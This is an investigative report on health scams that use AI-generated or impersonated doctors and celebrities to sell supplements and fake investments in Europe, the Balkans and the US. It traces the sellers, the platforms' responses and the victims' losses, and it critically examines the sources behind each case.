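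AAP FactCheck looked at one seller. *From Doctors to Healers*, published in September 2026 by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, covers 232 Facebook profiles and pages that offer health advice in English or Spanish. Together they have more than 81.5 million followers. This total overstates the audience for fake doctors, because the accounts also include AI-generated grandparents and traditional healers, and a person who follows five accounts is counted five times. About 84 of the accounts (36.2%) post videos that include AI-generated characters posing as doctors. Only 37 accounts present themselves as doctors, with a white coat or stethoscope in the profile picture and often a "Dr" in the name. The rest of the 84 probably feature a doctor only occasionally.

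Twenty-nine of those 37 publish in Spanish. All 29 had spread false claims about illness, and 41% had done so about cancer. A "Dr Alejandro Gómez" told viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells and offered an e-book to anyone who commented "NATURAL". The video had more than 19,000 views, and one commenter thanked the doctor for his advice. Google's Gemini found the SynthID watermark in the video. Another account called itself "Dra Barbara", but its profile picture was labelled "Dr K. Smith".

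These accounts mainly sell supplements, guides and books, as do similar accounts on Instagram. Maldita.es' *AI-generated Doctors are Selling you Unauthorised Products on Instagram* (2026) tracked 25 invented doctors there, with 3.6 million followers and 397 million views. Sixteen of them sold products, including a few beauty products such as serums against baldness. All but one of the accounts were less than a year old, and 11 had already changed their name. The account "Dr. Marlon Campbell" began the year as a lemon in a white coat, then became a doctor with Asian features, and by July was an African American doctor promoting a brand of supplements. It kept its followers through each change, so its owner did not have to build a new audience. Accounts with an audience can also be resold, and Maldita.es' *Meta is giving its “verified” blue check to AI-generated “doctors” and “healers”* (2026)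 reports that the people behind one account valued it at more than €26,000.

Sellers in this business don't always claim a medical title. Among 250 related Instagram accounts, Maldita.es (2026) found an "Amish herbalist" and a monk whose profiles followed the same template. Almost all of the accounts had something to sell.

### The lawsuit over Rosabella's doctors

None of these inquiries uncovered the inner workings of the operations making the videos, but a US lawsuit has come closer. In February 2026 the supplement maker Humann sued a competitor, Ambrosia Brands, over TikTok videos for its Rosabella brand, whose products include beetroot powder. According to the complaint, all or nearly all of the "doctors" in the videos are fictitious and AI-generated. One video, posted on 14 June 2025 by an account called "poormaninla", opens with a speaker in scrubs and then cuts to a doctor in a white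 coat who praises the product.

404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes how people made videos like these, drawing largely on tutorials the makers had posted. Harry Chang, a video maker from New Zealand, copied the script of another account's liver-cleansing video and changed it to present the remedy as an African or Asian secret. He generated a woman in a surgical mask with Google's Veo 3 and a second woman, speaking on a stage, with the avatar program HeyGen. He picked a voice from a collection he had made in ElevenLabs, a speech generator, and put everything together in an ordinary video editor. The video had 1.3 million views, and Chang claims in his tutorial that it earned him $67,420.

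That money came from commissions, which video makers earned when someone bought a Rosabella product through the link on their video. Luca Washenko, the brand's founder, boasted of paying them more than $400,000 in a single month. Chang advised them to match the character to the customer, using a 50-year-old avatar for a 50-year-old buyer. Unlike a real doctor, an avatar can be a different age in each advertisement, which may help the seller as much as the low cost does.

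Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached the video makers in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and is therefore responsible for what they made. Ambrosia replies that Humann has alleged no facts showing that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to other people's conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it did not use AI-generated accounts and that its popularity came from real customers. That statement is hard to reconcile with a job advertisement from Washenko's company for an editor to produce ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. However, the advertisement doesn't mention doctors, and it would not by itself prove that Ambrosia directed the outside video makers. Humann is also a competitor. It sells its own beetroot product and argues that Rosabella's claims damage public confidence in it.

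A company can also use invented doctors on a larger scale and mostly without video. On 1 December 2026, seven newsrooms published an investigation that traced tens of thousands of Meta advertisements to Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells health apps and other products. Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren’t real. The €400 million business was*, counts more than 70 fake doctors and health experts in the company's marketing, as well as real physicians whose names it used without consent. Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse* is based on more than 30,000 advertisements, out of at least 135,669 that ran from seven Facebook pages. More than 3,000 of the sampled advertisements quoted an endocrinologist called "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", who appeared in at least 40 different photographs. Some of the pictures were AI-generated and others were stock photographs, as on TikTok in 2021.

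### With no real doctor to complain

The lipedema advertisement combined an invented "Dr. Suzanne" with footage of David Amron, and Amron pursued the copies. In 2021, Brems recognised her own clip and found eight colleagues in the same position. Nobody will recognise herself as "Dr L", because that doctor is invented.

Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes 18 TikTok accounts that its researchers found within hours by searching for "doctor advice" and following the app's suggestions. Most did not openly sell anything, though several had enough followers to qualify for TikTok's payments to creators. Some used the likenesses of Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, orthopaedic surgeons who present a podcast together. The podcast had already warned its followers about the fakes, and in one video a fake Zalzal wore a cap with the podcast's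 logo. After Science Feedback sent TikTok the list in February 2026, TikTok removed the accounts that had broken its rule against impersonation.

That rule is simplest to apply when there is a real person to compare with the fake. Another of the videos showed a man in surgical scrubs who claimed that raw cacao and beetroot could unclog arteries. Science Feedback did not name him, and he may be an invention or a real surgeon whom nobody has recognised. Proving that a doctor does not exist is much harder than asking a real one whether he made a video. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content, which gives it a reason to act against an unlabelled invented doctor. Invented doctors can also disappear quickly once journalists write about them. The batana oil accounts were gone within a week, and Meta told Maldita.es that it had acted against some of the 25 on Instagram. But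 reporters had complained about those accounts, and reporters reach only a small part of what is online.

The same gap affects who can sue. A real doctor can object to the use of their name and face, but the plaintiff in the Rosabella case is a competitor concerned about lost sales. The gap also affects the evidence, because no real doctor's office hears from the buyers. Media Matters, AAP FactCheck and 404 Media could count the invented doctors' advertisements, followers and views, but none of them interviewed a customer, and views don't measure purchases.

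Sellers who invent a doctor give up the trust that a real one has earned from patients such as Beth Holland, who trusted Amron because he had treated her. An avatar also can't give an honest testimonial, because a virtual persona cannot have used a product, as an official of the American advertising industry's self-regulator notes in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). Impersonating a real doctor is probably worth the extra risk for a rare or poorly understood disease with a handful of well-known specialists. For hair oil or toenail fungus, an invented doctor may be enough. Indicator reported in January 2026 on "Dr. Valentine", an avatar in surgical scrubs with more than 1.3 million followers, who praised the healing powers of hydrogen peroxide. When a health writer named Coffman told a relative that this was quackery, the relative answered that "this is a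 doctor and you're not."

ConsumerAffairs (2026) advises buyers to look up a doctor's name, credentials and workplace, and to distrust anyone who exists only on social media. This check can backfire when the doctor is impersonated, because a search for Amron leads to a real surgeon who does treat lipedema. A search for an invented doctor should find nobody, which ought to be enough to stop a careful buyer. But a buyer can't look up "Dr L", and "Alejandro Gómez" is a common name in Spanish, so a search would probably turn up several real doctors. A worried patient could mistake any of them for the man in the video.

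## Balkan doctors used to sell eye drops and a "miracle" cream

An elderly woman in Montenegro asked Vladimir Dobričanin, the surgeon and member of parliament in incident 1338, where she could buy the eye drops he was recommending. He wasn't recommending any, but he found a video of himself online that someone had altered with AI, "very crudely" in his view, to advertise drops that "certainly do not improve eyesight". Fake profiles on Facebook and Instagram also used him to sell remedies for five other complaints, from rheumatism to parasites.

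Hardly any doctor is an expert in all those complaints, so the seller was probably using Dobričanin's face to advertise whatever products it had. The woman's question also suggests that a crude fake can convince people, because she apparently believed the video and only wanted to know where the shop was.

Dobričanin told Balkan Insight that nobody could confirm what was in the products, and that the sellers often advised people to stop their prescribed treatment. He went to the police and complained to Facebook and Instagram, whose response he called "disappointing but expected". By his account, they told him it was not up to them to assess what is legal, then blocked him from receiving further information about the fake profiles. He may be describing the block that Facebook offers to people who report a profile, which hides the profile only from them. The article includes no reply from Meta.

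### From the advertisement to the shop

The advertisements linked to the website of a company called Limited Charm, which sold the remedies at steep discounts. Balkan Insight found the company in Montenegro's business register under the name Digital Edge, with an address in the town of Tuzi. In 2024 it had revenue of more than €1.6 million and a net profit of €75,637. It did not respond to the reporters.

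The company therefore kept less than five cents of each euro as profit. It is unclear how it spent the rest, but a large share probably went to advertising, since customers had to hear of the products before they could buy them. The products cost €39 each in 2023. At that price, €1.6 million would buy about 41,000 packages, which is a lot for a country of just over 600,000 people, although some buyers may have lived elsewhere.

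Few buyers seem to go to the police. Someone who has paid €39 for useless eye drops may not think it worth reporting. Police told Balkan Insight that 42 people in Montenegro had reported online scams in 2025, with losses of around €300,000. That averages about €7,000 each, far more than anyone is likely to spend on eye drops, so most of the money probably went into fake investments.

The reporters established where the links led, but not who made the video, ran the fake profiles or paid for the advertisements. A shop can profit from advertisements that outsiders make for a commission, as in the Rosabella case. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists both Limited Charm and Digital Edge among the alleged deployers of the AI system, although according to Balkan Insight these are two names for one company.

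The database also lists Nearest Edge, a supposed cryptocurrency trading platform, and refers to firms "reportedly linked to Digital Edge and Nearest Edge". Balkan Insight does not connect the two businesses. It mentions Nearest Edge as a separate example of identity abuse, in which fabricated stories about a former Montenegrin minister and a journalist lured people into investing. The article does not describe those stories as AI-generated, but the database lists both men among the people harmed by an AI system.

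### Fake endorsements before the deepfake

Balkan Insight reports that investigations in 2021 and 2023 had already drawn attention to the company's fake endorsements, but it does not name those investigations. *Network and Content Analysis of Limited Charm Products' Social Media*, by Vukčević, Ognjenović and Kubs, examines the company's advertising in Montenegro, Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina. It may well be the 2023 investigation, since one of its latest examples is from September of that year. It also reports that fact-checkers in the region had been warning about Limited Charm since 2021.

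The company grew despite the warnings. Its Montenegrin branch registered as a marketing agency in August 2020 and took in about €400,000 that year. The branch's revenue rose to about €650,000 in 2021 and €1.4 million in 2022.

Vukčević and colleagues found nearly 300 connected Facebook pages and groups. The 57 pages that openly advertised products had only about 1,000 followers each, but they also helped to run 24 groups with about 20,000 members each. Many of these groups were named after Orthodox saints and monasteries, such as St Basil of Ostrog, though no church was involved. The groups posted stories about miracles, love and kind strangers, often linking to websites that advertised the products, including a tea sold as a treatment for parasites.

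The most extravagant claims appeared on separate advertising pages, while Limited Charm's own website offered the same products without promising miraculous cures or using false testimonials. Other pages posed as independent reviews and reached people who searched for a product's name with the word "scam". One short article about a tea for diabetes used the Serbian word for fraud nine times, presumably so that suspicious buyers would find it and read that the tea was genuine. Looking a product up before buying it, as people are usually advised to do, may not have helped, because the network had filled the first page of Google's results with its own reviews.

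Some of the text was nonsense. An article about an anti-cellulite gel cited a "Mayonnaise Institution", perhaps a garbled reference to the Mayo Clinic, and a page about the parasite tea switched halfway through to describing a rock band from Budapest.

The network was already using supposed endorsements from doctors. Its YouTube videos, made from stock footage, used the same automated voice for "Dr. Marko," who sold the parasite tea, and "Dr. Evan," a self-described cardiologist who sold HyperTea, a product for high blood pressure. In 2022 someone made up an interview in which Branimir Nestorović, a real Serbian lung specialist, recommended a tea for infertility. The following year, a fake news story in the style of Montenegro's public broadcaster claimed that police had arrested a senior doctor in Podgorica, the capital, for telling the truth about blood pressure drugs. According to the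 story, he said that only HyperTea could help.

None of this required a deepfake, but fraudsters soon used one to impersonate Danilo Jokić, then director of the Podgorica Health Center. They used it in late 2023 to sell preparations for rheumatism and for cleaning blood vessels, according to *Without proper oversight, AI technologies can become a threat* (Perišić, 2024). Jokić may be the doctor from the false arrest story. He reported the fraud to the police two years before Dobričanin's case became public. Perišić names the Facebook page, Heart Wellness, but not the company that supplied the products.

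### A cream in Albania

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1451* (2026) concerns a cream, a product Balkan Insight does not mention among the remedies sold in Dobričanin's name. In the summer of 2025, a video on Facebook showed Skënder Brataj, an emergency physician, and Blendi Fevziu, one of Albania's best-known television journalists, promoting a "miracle" cream. In the original report, for the news site Gazeta Tema, Vladimir Karaj wrote that the video had been circulating since Monday, which is probably why the database dates the incident to Monday, 30 June.

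Some people believed the video and contacted or visited the emergency services to ask for treatment. Brataj directs Albania's national emergency service, so they went where they expected to find him. Few people would ask the emergency services for a moisturiser, which suggests that the advertisement promised to treat a disease. The entry does not name the cream or the illness it was supposed to cure, or record how many people came or whether anyone had bought the cream.

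Brataj has since said that he had reported several such cases, in which sellers used his name and image for medical products, according to Jushi's *Chat doesn't cure you, the doctor does!* He complained that doctors lacked protection and an effective response, which left them exposed to threats and forced to justify themselves.

More than one seller used Fevziu's likeness. Another fake video showed him interviewing the neurosurgeon Mentor Petrela about a technique that supposedly restored eyesight within seven days and that doctors had kept hidden. Both men denied it, and Petrela told the fact-checkers that he had gone to the police, according to Prishtina Insight's *Albanian Speaking Journalists, Doctors, and Artists Targeted in AI-Driven Health Scams*. In January 2026, Fevziu opened an episode of his programme *Opinion* by telling viewers that he knew nothing about medicine and that what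 they were seeing was mostly AI.

Pustina, writing for the Albanian fact-checking site Faktoje, describes a similar sales pitch that didn't use a deepfake. A web page imitated the Facebook profile of *Opinion* and announced that an Albanian student had discovered how to restore sight at any age. Clicking anywhere on the page opened the advertised product. The student appeared again in December 2025, in a fake news report attributed to Kosovo's public broadcaster, this time with a formula for diseased joints.

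### Local faces for a standard advertisement

Product names also appear in more than one country. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1452* (2026), a Facebook video from March 2026 used the Albanian cardiologist Spiro Qirko and the journalist Ilir Topi to sell "Hyper Caps" for high blood pressure in Kosovo. Both men denied any involvement, and the product was not on Kosovo's list of authorised medicines. Ten months earlier, Serbian fact-checkers wrote about advertisements for "HyperCaps", also for high blood pressure, that presented Slobodan Obradović, a real doctor at the Military Medical Academy in Belgrade, as the inventor. *Univerzum onlajn prevara* (Subotić and Koledin, 2025) adds that an advertisement for the capsules copied the look of a Croatian news site.

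The shared name fits Atherton's remark that a scam template can cross borders while using someone familiar in each place. To change the doctor, the seller needs only some footage of someone local viewers know, and can keep the product, the price and most of the script. The shared name does not prove, however, that one company was behind all three versions.

Sellers targeting the Balkans have good reasons to use local doctors in their videos. American celebrities do appear in the region's advertising, and fake reviews of Limited Charm's products mentioned Oprah Winfrey, but a Montenegrin doctor speaks the local language and practises nearby. A surgeon who sits in parliament is also familiar to the public as a politician. Because most people in Kosovo speak Albanian, sellers can use one video of a doctor or presenter from Albania in both countries.

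Pairing a doctor with a journalist makes the advertisement look like an ordinary television interview. Albanian viewers have some reason to find it plausible, because real programmes have also carried hidden advertising. An official at Albania's broadcasting regulator told Jushi that over two years it had identified six cases of covert advertising or illegal promotion of health products, in which presenters or guests effectively acted as salespeople.

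The doctor's speciality seems to matter less here than in the lipedema advertisement. Petrela is a neurosurgeon, yet the video presented him as curing poor eyesight. Krypometër, a fact-checking service in Kosovo, found other cases in which the makers changed a real doctor's field to suit the product. Almost anyone might buy eye drops, so a famous face and a medical title may be enough to sell them.

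Most of these sellers, however, don't use a well-known doctor. Subotić and Koledin found that advertisers in Serbia usually invented one, with a common name like "Dr Ana Petrović" and a stock photograph, and only sometimes used a real doctor's identity. Krypometër counted more than 170 fake health stories aimed at Kosovo between January and August 2025 but verified only seven that misused pictures of Albanian doctors, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Targeted by News Reports Promoting False Cures*. Dobričanin and Brataj could speak to reporters, so their cases are better documented than most.

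Medical misinformation does not require AI either. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Krypometër identified more than 220 items of medical misinformation and classified 83 of them, or 37%, as AI-generated. The rest must have relied on older methods, such as stock photographs, false quotations and real interviews taken out of context.

### Who the sellers are

Many sellers are hard to trace. Of the 170 stories aimed at Kosovo, 50 came from websites in North Macedonia, and Krypometër named Ukraine as another important source. Andreja Mihailović, head of Women4Cyber Montenegro, told Balkan Insight that advertisements with fake statements often lead to servers abroad, where the Montenegrin authorities have no jurisdiction. Some posts disappear before an investigation is over.

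The advertisements credited the remedies to doctors and celebrities and did not name the seller, so a product's name alone was of little use in tracing who sold it. Because the sellers take orders by calling buyers back, Subotić and Koledin posed as customers and left their number on the order pages for three products. For two of the products, the women who called named businesses that the researchers had already linked to those products through a logo on one box and identical packaging on another website. The companies did not answer questions.

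Vukčević and colleagues obtained packages of HyperTea whose label named the producer as Monetize Ad, a digital marketing agency in Bosnia and Herzegovina that listed Limited Charm as a subsidiary. A marketing agency is unlikely to make medicinal tea itself, but it could have hired a manufacturer. A former call-centre worker said staff who rang customers in Croatia were told to give a false address in Zagreb. The worker's colleagues spoke Russian among themselves, and managers said the headquarters were in Georgia, which the worker could not confirm. Managers also told staff that the products were harmless and more or less a placebo.

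This is one anonymous person's account of a few months' work, so it is weak evidence about who owned the business. Its description of the telephone sales is more credible, because customers also complained of persistent calls from sales staff.

### The network broken up in May 2026

Police and prosecutors have since exposed a much larger business that sold supplements in nearly the same way. On 12 May 2026, authorities in 15 countries acted against a group that they estimate had taken at least €240 million. According to *Takedown of criminal group selling fake medicines and supplements* (2026), a statement by Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, the sellers advertised through hundreds of sites and pages on the web and social media, many of which featured invented doctors or a celebrity's name and picture. When a visitor filled in a form, a call-centre operator posing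 as a doctor or medical specialist rang back and sold them a supplement as a treatment for a serious or incurable disease.

The group had sold more than 400 differently named supplements since 2019. When a product attracted too many complaints, the sellers relaunched it under a new name. Vukčević and colleagues had noticed the same practice in the Balkans, where old products seemed to return in redesigned packages. According to Eurojust, the supplements all had similar ingredients and no effect on the body, and some victims had stopped taking the treatment their doctors had prescribed. Eurojust also said that laboratories had not yet analysed the supplies seized in the raids, so the finding about ingredients presumably rests on earlier samples.

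Some later figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, are higher. The Brussels Times' *Europol helps dismantle €240m counterfeit medicine network across Europe* (2026) reports at least nine arrests, 138 searches and seized assets worth at least €17.7 million. It also says the organisation had operated for nearly two decades, whereas Eurojust's account begins in 2019. The organisation may have been older than the supplement scheme, but neither agency explains the difference. The €240 million is the value of the transactions, although BTA's *International Operation Targeting Network Selling Fake Medicines and Supplements Ongoing in Bulgaria* calls it profit. If the network's margin was similar to Digital Edge's, its profit could have been far smaller.

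Romanian investigators began their case after victims came forward. According to BNR's *International fraud ring sold supplements as miracle cures* (2026), the Bulgarian complaint came from Miroslav Nenkov, a former acting health minister who was shown in the advertisements. He told prosecutors that sellers were using his name and image to promote products of unclear origin. The prosecutors later combined his case with others, including one based on a doctor's report, and set up a joint investigation with four other countries, a much larger response than Dobričanin's complaint is known to have led to.

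Eurojust's statement does not mention AI. Komersant Ukrainian's *Counterfeit medicines worth hundreds of millions of euros*, citing Europol's press service, lists deepfakes among the group's methods, along with fake recommendations from doctors and imitation news. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Fuel Massive International Dietary Supplement Scam* describes the ads as AI-generated in its title and places the network in Sofia, but its summary is machine-generated. Eurojust's statement places the central warehouse in Bulgaria but names no headquarters, and the authorities detained some of the main members in Poland, Romania and Moldova. The call centres that police targeted were in Moldova and Romania, according to The Brussels Times.

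The group probably used deepfakes, but they can't explain most of its income. The group made as much as €70 million of the €240 million in 2021. Montenegro's computer emergency team told Balkan Insight that the misuse of public figures' images and voices grew most from 2022, when AI tools became widely available and easy to use. By then the network already had call centres, websites and fake doctors.

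Digital Edge is much smaller than the network. If the €240 million covers the period since 2019, the network took in about €33 million a year, some twenty times the Montenegrin company's 2024 revenue. The two charged similar prices, with the boxes seized in Romania selling for an average of €35, and both used invented or impersonated doctors. But Montenegro was not among the 15 countries that took part in the operation, and the authorities' statements don't mention Limited Charm or Digital Edge. The two may be similar only because this is how people sell supplements that no pharmacy will stock.

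## A doctor's face selling an investment, and Elon Musk's selling a diabetes cure

Maurine Meleck, 82, had saved about $200,000 for her grandson Josh. She has raised him since he was six, and at 28 he still lives with her in Ponte Vedra Beach, Florida, because he is autistic and can't live alone. On Facebook she saw a video of a doctor she admired from the autism community. The doctor in the video was recommending an investment, while those in the Balkan advertisements were selling eye drops and capsules. She lost nearly all the money.

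Her case is incident 1314. Atherton lists it among the health scams, although it involves no health product. The same list includes incident 1317, in which a fake Elon Musk, rather than a doctor, sells a diabetes cure.

### How Meleck lost her savings

The database entry has one report attached, *'Just heartless'* (2025), by the local television station First Coast News. "It looked completely real, his face, his voice, everything," Meleck told the station. But as Meleck writes in her GoFundMe appeal, *Help autism Grandma who was scammed out of her life savings*, she is blind in one eye and would probably have missed any flaws. No outlet reports that anyone else examined the video, or quotes the doctor denying that he made it. The video was almost certainly a fake, because a well-known doctor is unlikely to have talked a stranger out of her savings, but nobody can say how good a fake it was.

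According to another local station, Action News Jax, the false doctor warned her that the stock market was about to crash and offered her somewhere safer to put her money. In the fullest local account, The Citizen's *Elderly Ponte Vedra Beach Woman Spent Decades Protecting Autistic Grandson*, he talked with her for months about Josh's needs and what would happen to Josh after her death, and only then suggested cryptocurrency. The Citizen says he appeared in AI-generated video but not whether he did so live. A few recorded clips, with a person typing messages in between, would have been easier to produce than live video and probably good enough.

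The accounts also differ on how the scammer got the money. First Coast News says the scammer obtained her online banking details and drained the savings. The Citizen says she handed over passwords and PINs and also moved money between accounts herself. Landes mentions cheques in *Florida Grandmother Loses $200K to AI Deepfake Doctor Scam*, an article on the technology site Gadget Review. All of these accounts could be true, since the fraud went on for months. The details could matter for a refund, because American rules protect bank customers better when a thief makes a transfer than when the customer does, but none of the reports mentions a claim against her bank.

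There is no sign that Meleck recovered any of her money. She reported the fraud to the St. Johns County Sheriff's Office, and News4JAX's *A grandmother says a ‘doctor’ made her believe she could increase her life savings* described the investigation as ongoing in December 2025. She told Action News Jax that she wasn't optimistic. By May 2026, 306 people had donated $20,550 to her appeal, about a tenth of what she lost.

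The fraud affected Meleck's health, even though it sold her an investment and not a medicine. She told First Coast News that she lost 20 pounds, couldn't sleep, and was so angry with herself that she had "difficulty functioning". She told Action News Jax that she couldn't eat either. She had no one nearby to ask about the investment, and realised what had happened only when she mentioned it to a friend.

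The Citizen also reports that the government cut Josh's disability payments and Meleck's own Social Security, supposedly because the tax service still believed she had the $200,000. That explanation sounds garbled, since the Social Security Administration, not the tax service, pays both benefits. She may have taken the savings out of a retirement account. The tax service would then have counted the withdrawals as income, and a higher income can raise the Medicare premiums deducted from Social Security payments. That would not explain the cut to Josh's payments.

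### Was the doctor Pierre Kory?

Landes identifies the doctor as Pierre Kory, an American physician who advocated disputed treatments for COVID-19, and says the real Kory had nothing to do with the scheme. The four local outlets, Meleck's appeal and the database entry do not name the doctor.

Landes does not say where the name came from, and Gadget Review says that AI assists its editing. But the article contains details that the local reports lack, such as Meleck's rent of $1,650 a month and her remark that the video was "obviously AI", so Landes may have drawn on an interview that the article doesn't mention. The article also says the video promoted a "special fund" in the "Quantum Financial System", an imaginary replacement for the banks that features in online conspiracy theories. This fits the crash warning that Action News Jax reported, because someone who expects the markets to collapse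 has a reason to want a new system.

However, the local reports describe a doctor from the autism community, while Landes describes Kory only as an advocate of COVID-19 treatments. One man could fit both descriptions, but the identification is unconfirmed because it relies on a single article that names no source. Repeating it as fact would be unfair to Kory.

The AI Incident Database gives two dates for the incident, both probably about a year too late. Its official date is 2 December 2025, the day the GoFundMe appeal began, but the editor's note in the same entry says that Meleck came across the video around 1 October 2025. The Citizen puts the first contact in the autumn of 2024, and Landes puts it in October 2024. The editor may have taken "last October" in Action News Jax's December 2025 report to mean 2025, though it could also mean 2024. The station also said that the money was sent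 over a matter of months, but October 2025 was only two months before the appeal.

Landes may also have the wrong year. The article says police confirmed on 11 November 2024 that the money was gone, which would leave only a few weeks for the long conversations in The Citizen's account. Action News Jax says Meleck went to the sheriff the month before its report, which was November 2025.

### The 17-hour cure

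There is even less evidence for the Musk video. In late December 2025 the rapper Boosie Badazz wrote on X that he had just seen a video "where Elon Musk is saying something about curing diabetes in 17 hours". He asked Musk to have someone contact his assistant, because he wanted to be rid of the disease in 2026. Complex's *Boosie Badazz Asks Elon Musk to Cure His Diabetes* quotes the post and says he may have fallen for a deepfake, "though there's no way to tell".

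The AI Incident Database's entry, based on a single article, says that Boosie "reportedly encountered and amplified the video". Complex quotes him describing a video but does not say that he shared it. Neither Complex nor the entry says where the video ran or what, if anything, it was selling, so the incident rests on Boosie's description of what he saw.

Boosie had good reason to be interested. According to Atlanta Black Star, he has had type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, since he was 19. In 2015 he vomited on stage and had to stop a concert in New York after his insulin went to the wrong city. Someone with type 1 diabetes who believed in a 17-hour cure and stopped injecting insulin could die within days. There is no report that Boosie did this or bought anything.

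### From the fake news page to the bottle

The video he described closely resembles advertisements that had run on Facebook since at least February 2025. Engadget's *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes*, published that March, traced the ads from the first clip to the sale.

They usually opened with deepfakes of Fox News presenters, who said that Musk had made a discovery the drug companies wanted to hide. In one version, the companies had put a $78 million bounty on his head and he had fled the country. *INAUTHENTIC Ads On Facebook Use FAKE Quotes From Karoline Leavitt* (Malashenko, 2025) examined a variant in which a clone of the White House press secretary's voice announced his departure. Fox News denied any involvement. Musk then appeared in altered footage from a real event. *Fabricated video shows Elon Musk promoting a diabetes cure* (Ahmed, 2025) traced one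 clip to his appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast the previous November, in which he had not mentioned diabetes.

The advertisements never explained the cure. They said it needed a "common fruit", a frozen lemon, or a lemon and a pair of socks, and told viewers to follow a link to learn more before someone wiped the guide from the internet. Many of the videos ended with several minutes of silence over a still picture of a clock or a calculator. Engadget found this bizarre and did not explain it. The makers may have hoped that the long, silent ending would confuse automatic checks.

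The link led to an imitation of a news site such as Fox News, CNN or Yahoo. These pages usually had no obvious link to a supplement, only another video, sometimes more than 20 minutes long. Many used old footage of Barbara O'Neill, an Australian naturopath, with AI-generated speech. Australian authorities have permanently banned O'Neill from providing health services, after she claimed, among other things, that baking soda could cure cancer. Engadget found no evidence that she was involved, and scammers often impersonate her.

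The video ended with a link to a time-limited offer on a supplement called Gluco Revive, which contains juniper berry powder and bitter melon extract. The product's own marketing mentions "blood support" and more energy but doesn't claim to treat diabetes. The seller can therefore make the illegal claim in a video that disappears within days, while the supplement stays on sale at Amazon and on Walmart's website with a vague but legally safer description.

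One buyer complained on Amazon that "Dr. O'Neil" had promised a change "in about 17 hours" but that he or she saw no difference after seven days. This review is the best available link to incident 1317. It predates Boosie's post by at least nine months, and 17 hours is such an unusual figure that the video Boosie saw probably came from the same family of advertisements. The shared figure doesn't prove that the same people made them, because these sellers copy each other's scripts.

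A page called "Healthy Style" paid Meta between $300 and $399 for an advertisement that appeared 5,000 to 6,000 times, or about five to eight cents per appearance. Another supplement sold in the same way, Gluco Freedom, cost $294 for a 180-day supply, so two orders would have paid for the advertisement. Engadget saw Amazon listings for Gluco Revive that indicated thousands of sales in a month, but nobody knows how many of those buyers had seen a fake Musk.

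### Medical authority and fame

Meleck had followed the doctor for years, and he seemed to care about people like Josh. She presumably didn't think that being a doctor gave him any special knowledge of cryptocurrency, but the scammers used her trust in his character more than in his training, which is why it could carry over so easily from autism to money. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) cites a researcher, Malkoç, who uses "embodied authority transfer" for deepfakes that lend a real clinician's authority to a false health claim. Meleck's case suggests that this authority can also be lent to claims that aren't about health.

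Scammers can sell a false investment without a doctor's face. Steve Beauchamp, also 82, lost more than $690,000 after watching a deepfake of Musk recommend one, according to The Star's *How ‘deepfake Elon Musk’ became the Internet’s biggest scammer* (2024). He first invested $248, then emptied his retirement account over several weeks. Musk is a plausible adviser on getting rich. A doctor from the autism community would be useless for reaching most investors, but he may have been the ideal person to reach Meleck.

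Musk has no medical training, and the diabetes advertisements turned this into an advantage by presenting him as a powerful outsider who had found what the drug companies were hiding. PolitiFact's *Altered video appears to show RFK Jr. promoting diabetes cure* describes a fake Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the nominee for health secretary, who attacked "white-coated culprits" before offering a cure. His script was almost the same as Musk's. In the clip that Ahmed examined, the fake Musk promised "a new natural bedtime trick you can start doing tonight", and in Kennedy's the trick was an apple cider vinegar recipe.

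Meta's systems also seem to have flagged the "Healthy Style" advertisement for Musk's fame rather than its medical claim. They removed the ad, which was selling a diabetes cure, because it lacked the disclaimer required for political and social issues. Musk was working for President Trump at the time, which may be why the ad was treated as political.

Musk's fame got people to click, but O'Neill gave the long talk before the sale, and the disappointed buyer remembered her as a doctor. A retiree called Ramsubhag lost more than $300,000 in a similar scheme that used Musk's name. According to AARP's *Criminals Are Using Elon Musk’s Image to Promote Bogus Investments, Fake Products*, the scammers passed him on to a "Professor Steve Brown", a supposed financial expert. In both schemes, a celebrity attracted the customer, and then someone with a title, or an apparent one, took over.

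Some people have both medical authority and fame. O'Rourke (2023), in *Altered videos appear to show Wolf Blitzer, Dr. Mehmet Oz*, examined earlier fake videos promoting a diabetes cure that used Oz, a heart surgeon far better known for his television programme. Any count of deepfake doctors would include Oz, but it's impossible to say how much of his value to the seller came from his being a surgeon and how much from his television fame.

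### What to count as a deepfake doctor

Whether these two incidents count as "deepfake doctor" cases depends on the definition. Of the five entries in the February analysis that involve doctors or health claims, four show a fake doctor and four promote something for health. Meleck's case is only in the first group, and Musk's is only in the second.

The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, would count fewer cases. It wants a ban on AI-generated or altered content that uses a physician's identity without consent, falsely conveys the physician's endorsement, and is likely to mislead "a reasonable patient in a health-related decision". The cases of Dobričanin's eye drops and the lipedema cream fit that definition, but the invented doctors on TikTok do not because they use no real physician's identity. Meleck lost far more than any buyer of a cream, but her case is excluded because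 her decision was financial.

The choice matters even more for money than for the number of cases. Beth Holland paid $300 for the lipedema cream and got her money back, while Meleck lost about $200,000. Adding the two together as losses to deepfake doctors would give a total that came almost entirely from an investment fraud. Press reports can inflate the losses much further. First Coast News follows Meleck's story with the FBI's total of $50.5 billion in losses since 2020 from "scams like these", but that total covers fraud in general, most of which involved neither a doctor nor a deepfake.

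## Doctors and hospitals that tried to have the fakes removed

David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool and a children's public health doctor who studies inequality, has given one of the fullest accounts of trying to have a deepfake of himself removed. He doesn't use TikTok, but on 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was on it.

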